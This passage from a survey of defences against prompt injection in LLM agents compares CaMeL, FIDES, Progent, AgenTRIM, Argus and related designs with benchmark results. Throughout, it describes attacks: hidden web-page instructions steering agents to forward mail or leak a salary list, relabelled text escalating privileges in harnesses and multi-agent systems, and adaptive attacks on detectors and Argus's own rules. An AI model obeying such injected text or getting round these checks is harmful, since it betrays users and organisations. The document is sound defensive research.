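where $\ell$ is the trust level. This is pessimistic, since the model may have ignored the web page entirely, but the scaffolding can't reliably tell which sources influenced the output. Summarising or saving the text doesn't raise its level. Only someone with authority can do that, by endorsing it.

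Suppose the office worker asks the agent to write a short report on the supplier's delivery terms using the supplier's website, have a subagent check the spelling, and email the report to the worker.

| Text | Sources | Label | What it can determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | User | Trusted | Which tools run, what the subagent does, who gets the email |
| The web page | Supplier | Untrusted | The wording of the report |
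| The draft | Request and web page | Untrusted | The body of the email |
| The task "check this draft's spelling" | Request | Trusted | What the subagent does |
| The corrected draft | Task and draft | Untrusted | The body of the email |

The harness gives the subagent the task as a user message and the draft as separate data. When the subagent reads the draft, its own trust level drops to untrusted, so it can still return corrected text but can't send an email or delete a file. If the web page contains an instruction to give amounts in euros, the subagent might still change the currency, because labeling text as untrusted doesn't make a model less likely to follow instructions in it.

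The task keeps its trusted label only if the main agent writes it before reading the web page. If it writes the task afterward, the page is one of the task's sources, and the harness shouldn't present the task as the user's request. The harnesses that He and colleagues tested do so, which makes instruction privilege escalation possible. But a harness that applied the rule strictly would take away most of an agent's powers as soon as the agent read any outside text, and most useful tasks involve reading some.

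### Six patterns for restricted agents

One solution is to limit what agents can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
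|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | The contents of those calls, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
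| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Values that the privileged model passes on without seeing them |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Steps before the deletion, such as a database query |

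Plan-then-execute would suit the supplier report because the request alone shows that the agent has to read a page, write a draft and email it to the worker, though the website could still fill the report with nonsense. Map-reduce suits a search for invoices in a folder. A model reads each file separately and answers only yes or no, so the worst outcome is that a hostile file is counted as an invoice.

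The paper supports the patterns with ten example designs, such as a customer-service chatbot and a résumé screener, instead of attack tests. This is reasonable because the guarantees follow from what the software makes impossible. But the patterns fit some agents much better than others. For a software-engineering agent, the paper lists only the dual-LLM pattern. It calls it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models.

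### CaMeL: planning before reading

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) developed it into a system for a wide range of tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the supplier report, the program would fetch the page, have a quarantined model write the draft, and email it to the worker. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the draft in a variable whose contents the privileged model never sees.

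This design provides control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a requirement that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, but can't add a new one. If the web page contains an instruction to forward the worker's mail, the instruction has no effect, because the model that reads the page has no access to the email tool.

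A fixed plan doesn't protect the values inside it. Suppose the worker wants the report sent to the contact address on the supplier's website. The quarantined model has to find that address, and a hostile page could contain a false one. CaMeL therefore tags every value with metadata called capabilities, which record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the capabilities and allows or denies the call. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from the user.

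*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantee assumes the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. Somebody also has to label the data correctly and write suitable policies.

CaMeL's developers reported that it used about 2.8 times as many tokens but had few other drawbacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) accordingly described its task performance as comparable. Later tests by other researchers found the same strong security but much lower task completion.

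| Test of CaMeL on AgentDojo | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers, with o3 | 77% | None of the kind it covers |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% (49 of 97) | Not tested |
| *Kairos* | 40.4% | 0.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | 30% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |

*Kairos* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) both present rival defences, so the researchers had less reason to tune CaMeL than its developers did. The tests also used different models and settings, so the spread in results has no single explanation.

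Results from Nikolaou and colleagues suggest why CaMeL fails some tasks. In their test, which included no attacks, CaMeL failed to complete 48 tasks. In 22 of these, the plan didn't do what the user wanted. In another 17, both CaMeL and the researchers' own system blocked the plan for breaking a policy. The researchers' system completed the remaining nine, and most such disagreements arose because CaMeL also checks who may read a file. A better planning model should fix many of the 22 faulty plans, but it can't complete a task that the policies forbid.

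CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. It covered 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo in advance, which avoids running plans that CaMeL would later stop. The other six depend at least partly on facts that emerge only while the plan is running.

### FIDES: letting the planner look

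CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything in advance. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets it decide one step at a time. Information-flow control means labelling data and checking the labels wherever the data goes. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. If the agent combines two documents, only people on both lists may read the result:

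$$\{A,B,C\} \cap \{B,C,D\} = \{B,C\}$$

When a tool returns data that would lower the planner's trust level, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model work on it.

If the next step depends on the content of the data, the planner can open the variable, but this lowers its own level and it loses access to most of the important actions. A safer option is to ask the quarantined model a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and accept only yes or no. A policy can let the planner act on this answer because a yes or no can hardly carry an instruction. A hostile email could still cause a wrong answer.

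FIDES checks two main policies. An important action can go ahead only if the decision to take it rests on trusted data, and a message can go out only if every recipient may read its contents. Costa and colleagues show that such checks can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two states of the stored data that differ only in their secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, and let $g$ be the effect of a particular sequence of steps. Then

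$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

If the agent takes the same steps, changing the secrets doesn't change any data that an outsider may see. This property doesn't cover what the choice of steps reveals. If the agent books a room only when a confidential message approves the budget, anyone who sees the booking learns something about the message.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the policies reduced it to zero. Averaged over the benchmark's four environments, FIDES with policies completed 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent and 42% for the basic agent under the same policies. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent under those policies grew to 16 percentage points.

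The result of zero successful attacks depends on accurately labeling untrusted data. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to label its own data without knowing where attacks will come from.

#### Counting the approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that comparisons like 50% against 84% are unfair because the undefended agent is scored as if it could act freely, whereas real products such as GitHub Copilot ask the user before most important actions. They therefore measured what share of tasks each agent could finish without asking. With o3-mini, the basic agent finished 24.3%, FIDES 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a successor built on FIDES, 59.1%.

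PRUDENTIA gives the planner the labels and policies, so the planner can choose steps that won't need approval. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a whole text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

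PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for browsing agents, without asking for approval. However, the only user tasks were posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on the page's content.

The argument about approvals is convincing for products that already ask before acting, but weaker for products that rely on a trained model and rarely interrupt the user. Endorsement also makes each decision matter more, because a user who endorses a hostile email lets its author direct everything the agent does afterward. The tests assume that people always reject malicious actions, but tired users may not.

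### Agents that work from the screen

Keeping the planner away from outside text is hardest when the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, since almost anything on the screen may come from a stranger. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL by having the planner write branches for everything it might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo.

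Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in the OSWorld benchmark without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of performance is based on five attempts. With only one attempt, the figure is about 28%.

The researchers also adapted FIDES and got similar completion rates. Their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it resends the full history to the planner at every step.

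These versions ran without data policies, which are hard to write for an action like "click here", so a misleading picture on a page could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of its own plan. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but their attacks got past both checks.

### Lighter checks on tool calls

Some defences give up part of the guarantee to complete more tasks. Progent applies rules about which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, but doesn't track where the arguments came from. *Kairos* reports that 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Progent and that it completed 82.1% of tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. *SecureClaw* also found that Progent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

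Progent is also easier to adopt. Narisetty and colleagues note that it can sit between an existing agent and its tools, while CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner. Google and Microsoft have published code for CaMeL and FIDES, which other researchers have extended.

A Progent rule that allows email to suppliers can't distinguish an address the user typed from one that a web page supplied. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which checks provenance separately for each argument of a tool call. For example, an email's recipient must come from a trusted source, but its body may not need to.

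On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack when run with the three strongest of five models, and it completed 38.1–46.4% of tasks, 8–16 percentage points more than CaMeL. In simpler tests that supplied perfect provenance information, it stopped all attacks and completed every task. The remaining difficulty is therefore working out automatically where each value came from and what each argument requires. Other recent designs also address this problem. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), NeuroTaint tracks untrusted influence through both models and code, and Agent-Sentry checks whether that influence reached a sensitive argument.

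### Keeping labels when agents delegate

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if one agent's data can become another's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. The coordinating agent kept outside text away from its planner, but then inserted some of that text into a task for another agent. Although CaMeL worked as designed in every agent, the second agent treated the whole task as coming from its user, so its planner trusted the outside text and added an action nobody had requested.

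Researchers have shown that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more agents violates control-flow integrity if one of its tools returns untrusted data. This holds even if each agent satisfies the property alone.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends the instruction and the data through separate channels, as in the spelling example. The subagent's planner sees only the instruction. The data arrives with its labels attached, in variables that the planner can't read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement over separate CaMeL agents is tiny, so the main support for the protocol is the theoretical result and the working counterexample. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but the loss tends to shrink as models improve and was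 modest for the strongest ones.

He and colleagues found that two commercial harnesses already withhold some text from the model that reviews permissions. Claude Code leaves the text of scheduled tasks out of the record its reviewer reads, and Codex removes the text of persistent goals before later reviews. The reviewer then can't mistake that text for the user's approval, although the working agent still receives it as a user message. He and colleagues tested scheduled tasks and persistent goals only with the reviewer switched off, so it is unclear how much withholding the text helps.

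### What training and detectors achieve

Training a model to resist injected instructions avoids the restrictions on reading and tool use that make CaMeL and FIDES fail ordinary tasks. It has also become fairly effective. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test with 272,000 attacks, in which 13 leading models complied 0.5–8.5% of the time, but also a harder benchmark in which six models complied 13–43% of the time.

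Attackers can still succeed by trying repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding environments. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred, which is far too high for an agent that can move money.

Detectors and reviewing models can catch some injections that a model's training doesn't stop. In the August harness tests, a plain-language injection that had worked once in Qwen Code failed when He and colleagues turned on automatic permission review. In the FIDES tests, asking the model to discard tools it wouldn't need cut successful injections from 152 to 20, about as many as succeeded against FIDES without its policies.

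A detector's score on one benchmark can be misleading. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that performed perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the injections in another. Many trained models and detectors that did well in fixed tests have done much worse against attackers who adapted to the specific defence.

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent have faced much less of this kind of testing, so their low attack rates also come mostly from fixed benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test against Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have been weak. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. In this test, Progent also reduced task completion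 under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

Deterministic checks should hold up better than detectors because no wording can turn an untrusted label into a trusted one. An attacker can keep rewording an attack until a detector misses it. Against a deterministic check, the attacker has to find a mistake in the policy or the code, or achieve the goal through actions the policy allows.

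### What labels can't prevent

Labels protect actions much better than they protect facts. If a web page gives false delivery times, the agent can follow its plan correctly and still email the worker a false report. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. False data can sometimes affect actions too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that false data got past CaMeL's normal policies in 23.1% of tests, but never got past a strict mode that also tracks indirect influence.

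Some tasks require the agent to act on outside text, such as paying a bill or following the steps in a colleague's document. Costa and colleagues classified 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks as tasks of this kind, compared with 5% of its office tasks. FIDES deliberately blocks many of the banking tasks because the agent would have to read a file and then take an important action. Designers usually handle such cases by having the agent ask the user, who may not be able to tell a real bill from a fake one.

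Labels can also be wrong from the start. CaMeL and FIDES treat whatever the user types as trusted, including a paragraph copied from a stranger's website. According to Narisetty and colleagues, FIDES also treats unlabeled data as trusted, so if a developer forgets to label a new tool's output, that output is trusted and nobody may notice. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then block legitimate tasks.

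Even correct labels depend on the code that enforces them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans are written in a subset of Python, and that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove where information can flow. CaMeL's developers found that information can also leak indirectly, for instance through errors while a plan is running.

These designs also leave ordinary framework flaws in place. A provenance label would not have fixed Semantic Kernel's hotel search, which turned a city's name into program code even when the user had typed it. A malicious chat template can add instructions to the planner's prompt after the scaffolding has checked the labels. Anyone who can run code on the agent's server, as attackers could on unpatched Langflow servers, can change the labels or switch off the checks.

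## What limits the damage, and who has to act?

Suppose the office worker's agent follows hidden instructions in the supplier's report and tries to send the company's salary list to an outsider. A provenance label might have prevented this, but labels can be missing or wrong. The damage then depends on which tools the agent can call, which credentials it has, and what the computer allows programs to do.

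### Tool access decided at each step

Agents usually have all their tools throughout a task, so an injection at any step can make the agent use any of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access it needs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) applies this to each step of an agent's plan. If the first step is to calculate a total and the second is to email it, the agent has only the calculator during the first step. An instruction injected during the calculation can't make the agent send an email, because the email tool isn't available yet.

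*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) narrows an agent's tool access without needing a plan in advance. Before deployment, it lists the tools in the agent's code, then runs the agent to confirm that each tool exists and see what it does. Across 500 test agents, it found 99.7% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. A list like this could have revealed the download function that Semantic Kernel accidentally exposed to the model. AgenTRIM then labels tools that make lasting changes, such as sending money, as high-risk, and tools that only read data as low-risk.

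At each step $k$, the agent proposes a set of tools $S_k$. If $T_L$ and $T_H$ are the low-risk and high-risk tools, AgenTRIM makes available

$$T_k = \begin{cases} S_k & \text{if } S_k \subseteq T_H \\ T_L & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that requests reading tools can use any of them, while an agent that requests a high-risk tool gets only that tool. If it requests both kinds at once, it has to do the reading first. A second model then approves or rejects each high-risk call. It receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

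The filter can't stop a hijacked agent from requesting the email tool, so the defense relies heavily on the second model. More attacks succeeded when the researchers removed that model. But the second model reads the progress summary, which AgenTRIM writes partly from tool results, so hostile text could still reach it reworded.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, an old model, AgenTRIM cut the attack success rate from 24.3% to 2.3%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used one instruction to visit a web page, which AgenTRIM treats as harmless reading. Betser and colleagues acknowledge that reading can also be high-risk, such as when an agent has access to medical records. An organisation can relabel such tools, but it first has to identify them.

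The restrictions interfered little with legitimate work in these tests. Without attacks, the agent completed 77.1% of its tasks with the restrictions and 71.1% without them. The gain probably came from the progress summaries, because completion dropped significantly when the researchers removed them. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, completion fell slightly, from 67.4% to 66.0%. The restrictions also made tasks take about 1.8 times as long and cost about twice as much.

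A fixed restriction can also reduce an agent's task success. When Goel removed command-line access from an agent that needed only to read and write files, the unsafe runs stopped but task success fell by 10%. There were ten runs, so the drop may reflect a single failure.

An agent may find another way to finish a task after one of its actions is wrongly blocked, so completion rates can hide these errors. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate least-privilege systems, and recommends measuring false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented. The paper also lists things to restrict besides the choice of tool, including a tool's arguments (such as an email's recipient) and how much data the tool returns to the model.

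### Short-lived credentials and sandboxes

Restricting tools doesn't protect a password or key that an attacker can copy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six security agencies from five countries co-wrote, warns against static keys that several agents share. A stolen static key works until somebody notices and replaces it. The guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity with only the permissions its tasks require, and setting an expiry time on any rights the agent delegates.

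If a key expires after an hour, an attacker who later finds it in an old log can't use it. Expiry helps less while the attacker still controls the agent, because if the agent can request new keys, the attacker can use it to get them. The malicious Microsoft Agent Framework packages requested new cloud tokens from the machines they infected.

Goel notes that narrowly limited credentials need extra infrastructure and can interrupt work if they are too narrow. Goel's experiment tested removing secrets from the environment but didn't test making them expire, so the case for short-lived credentials is based on reasoning rather than measurement.

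Sandboxes instead confine the damage to what a hijacked agent can reach from inside. Goel rates their security benefit as high and their effect on autonomy and usability as medium, but these ratings are also judgements. A sandbox limits the agent's usefulness when a task needs something outside it, such as a package from the internet.

The openings that developers make in a sandbox are often its weak points, as with Semantic Kernel's download function and the credentials in some AgentCore sandboxes. A developer who uses a sandbox should check every function that crosses its boundary and every credential inside it.

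Some agents rely on filters that check the text of each command before it runs. A survey by the security company Adversa AI found these filters unreliable in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

### Enforcement below the agent

Whatever tools an agent uses, its programs can open a file or contact a server only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each request to the kernel is a system call. A check on system calls applies to what a program does, however the attacker worded the injection.

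*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence of this kind called Argus. Argus uses a Linux feature called eBPF to attach small monitoring programs to the kernel, so developers don't have to change the agent.

Argus first records the user's request, and it accepts text as part of that request only if the same text arrived through a channel the user controls, such as the terminal. If a harness labels a web page as a user message, Argus still excludes the page from the request. Relabelled text should therefore gain no system privilege under Argus, although nobody has tested Argus against the attacks of He and colleagues.

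A model then reads only the user's request and lists the files and servers the user named, with what the user wants done to each. If the user asks for a summary of a report, the agent may read the report but not delete it. Argus discards any right beyond reading unless the user's exact words support it.

Argus lets the agent do most reading, and any writing in its working folder, immediately. It holds back riskier actions, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file that existed before the session. If neither the request nor the administrator's settings permit the action, a second model judges whether it fits the request. Argus allows the action only if this model approves it with at least 70% confidence.

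Argus also marks any process that reads stored passwords or keys, and tracks that data through files and other processes. This helps against thefts made up of several steps that each look harmless. Being on the administrator's general list of approved addresses isn't enough for a server to receive data from a marked process.

When Argus rejects an action, it normally ends only the process responsible. The agent sees a failed command and can try another way to complete the task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

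Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with real commands in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times per model and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Harmless scenarios with a false alarm | User tasks completed, without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
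| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

On average, attack success fell by 28.6 percentage points. The 38.9% for GPT-5.1 seems to include a set of attacks on Argus itself that the other success rates leave out. Without those attacks, it would be about 44%, and the average fall would be about 27 points.

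Argus did best against attacks that tried to run commands, steal credentials or leak information from build logs. It did much worse when the injection arrived in an ordinary file, search result or web page. With every model except Opus 4.7, between 53% and 80% of those attacks still succeeded. They use the same system calls as normal work, so stopping them depends more on the second model, GPT-4.1 mini. That model makes many of the difficult decisions, though the kernel enforces every decision reliably.

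Six further attacks probed Argus's own rules. Argus stopped all six with Opus 4.7 but didn't lower their success rate with the other three models. Six is a small sample, but these attacks best represent what an attacker who has studied the defence would try.

The false alarms did little harm to users' tasks. With GLM-5.2, every harmless web task triggered one, yet the model's overall completion rate fell by less than a percentage point because the agent could usually find another way. Argus took about 21 milliseconds to start. The researchers don't report how long an action waits when the second model has to judge it, which could matter more in a long task.

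In the same tests with GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. One set of attacks put the hostile text in the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, so the tests included attacks that CaMeL isn't designed to stop.

Argus works only on Linux and tracks a single family of processes, so it can't connect the actions of agents that run as separate programs. It also can't prevent harm from actions the user authorised, such as writing false figures into a report. In the salary list example, it would presumably detect a connection to the company's mail server but not who the email was for, so the email tool would still have to check the recipient.

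### Dividing the work

Framework maintainers set the defaults. They can require a login, leave template code disabled, and block functions from using file paths outside a permitted folder. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that an agent stop and consult a person when it is uncertain.

Application developers have to choose which tools their agents get, what data goes into each prompt, and which actions need approval. Framework maintainers can't make these choices because they can't know, for example, that a travel-booking agent never needs the command line, or that only administrators should be able to change a particular record.

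Operators have to install fixes, but a fix doesn't show whether someone has already exploited the flaw. After the Semantic Kernel disclosures, Microsoft advised operators to work out when they were running an affected version, then search that period for signs that the agent had started unexpected programs, made suspicious connections, or left behind something designed to run again. If they find any, Microsoft advises them to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential the agent could use, and investigate what else the machine could reach.

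An operator can do this only with a record of which versions ran where and when. The joint guidance recommends a registry of outside components and points to US guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product. These help when the framework is hidden inside a product the operator bought. The joint guidance also advises keeping logs where the agent can't change them. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls in particular, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

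### Warnings or safe defaults?

Maintainers and their critics disagree about who is responsible when a developer uses a framework unsafely. LangChain's maintainers say Jinja2 templates are only for trusted sources. ServiceNow responded to the attack on its agents by clarifying its documentation. The best argument for holding the developer responsible is that a general-purpose library can't determine which of an application's inputs come from trusted sources. Strict defaults also break software that was working safely, as LangChain's Jinja2 restriction did.

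Critics reply that many people never change the defaults and may not know which ones are dangerous. AppOmni made this point about ServiceNow's team settings. The history of SQL injection supports it. According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and became rare only after years of data leaks led to better defaults and methods. Warnings existed for much of that time. The comparison fits framework flaws, which a safe default can prevent, better than prompt injection, which no default can rule out.

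Microsoft's response to the flaws in Semantic Kernel is closer to the critics' position. The company described the flaws as problems of agent architecture and tool design, fixed the framework, and told customers they didn't need to rewrite their agents. But Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, which covers the protocol for connecting agents to tools, says patching such bugs isn't enough because every layer needs security work.

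A warning seems sufficient when developers must deliberately turn on a risky option, such as LangChain's `allow_dangerous_paths`, but it is a poor defence when the default settings leave them vulnerable. Microsoft's decision to make the new upload protection in Semantic Kernel opt-in is therefore hard to justify, unless many applications depend on unrestricted uploads. How much defaults matter also depends on how many deployments keep them, and neither side has said how many do.

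### Official guidance

In December 2025, OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications to accompany its list of risks for language-model applications (OWASP, 2025). The new list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privilege. It also introduces a principle of "least agency", giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* names the main protections as operational constraints, strict input validation, least privilege and human oversight.

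David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no available protection fully removes. The most important safeguards are therefore ordinary code that limits what the system can do. David C also endorses reducing a model's privileges to those of any party whose text it processes, which is close to the low-water-mark rule. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model, David C writes.

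The joint guidance of May 2026, which the NCSC helped write, is stricter. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That would rule out much of what companies want agents for, including the payroll and procurement work in earlier examples.

This guidance cites Zero Trust Architecture, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document describing a general approach to security in which a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside a company's network. The document isn't specifically about agents, but its approach would have helped with control planes that trusted any request from the same machine.

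All four bodies support least privilege. OWASP and the joint guidance call for human oversight, and the joint guidance, like David C, emphasizes monitoring.

David C and the joint guidance differ more over filters. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The joint guidance recommends prompt-injection filters and lists of forbidden actions as part of a layered defence. Their advice is compatible if a filter is only an extra layer. But the joint guidance presents its measures in long lists without ranking them, so an organisation with little time could install a filter and leave the agent's permissions unchanged.

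### Can language models repair these flaws?

Language models can already write fixes for many ordinary software flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can also fix flaws that attackers can exploit only through a model. The researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in open-source AI components and found 41 of this kind. In 20 of those, the software ran code or an expression that a model had written, as Semantic Kernel's hotel search did.

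They tested 20 set-ups, pairing each of five repair agents with each of four models. Each agent received a description of the flaw but not the official fix. To pass, a patch had to block several versions of the attack and keep the software working.

On average, the success rate on the first attempt was 10.8% lower than for other kinds of flaw. Sixteen of the 20 set-ups fixed nothing in at least one category. The hardest categories were flaws in which the model writes a database query, chooses a tool or its arguments, or produces output that the software displays unsafely. These categories contain only seven, seven and four cases, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a set-up can't fix that kind of flaw.

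On average, 72.3% of the patches passed only the security tests or only the tests of normal function. For example, a patch for the hotel search that rejected every apostrophe would block the known attack, but also any search for L'Aquila.

The models in the study included GPT-5.2-Codex, and newer ones would probably do better. Human maintainers also write incomplete patches, as the follow-up fixes to LangChain and AgentCore showed. Somebody should test every patch, whether a person or a model wrote it, with several versions of the attack and with unusual but legitimate input.

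### Measures in order of evidence

This list ranks measures by how much published evidence supports them, not by how much protection they could give. Sandboxes, for example, rank low because the case for them so far rests mostly on reasoning, but they are still worth using.

1. Install fixes and record which versions are running. The repeated attacks on Langflow are strong evidence for this.
2. Remove secrets and tools that the agent doesn't need. Goel's small experiment supports both, and the case for removing secrets doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.
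3. Decide tool access at each step. AgenTRIM cut successful attacks by about 90% in a benchmark with 629 attack cases, but on an old model and without attackers who adapted to it.
4. Enforce limits through the operating system. Argus helped all four models in tests with real commands, but many attacks still succeeded against three of them.
5. Use sandboxes and short-lived credentials. The reasoning is strong, but known failures show that one careless opening can undo a sandbox.
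6. Require human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Goel expects this to give the most security for sensitive operations, but also warns that people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully.
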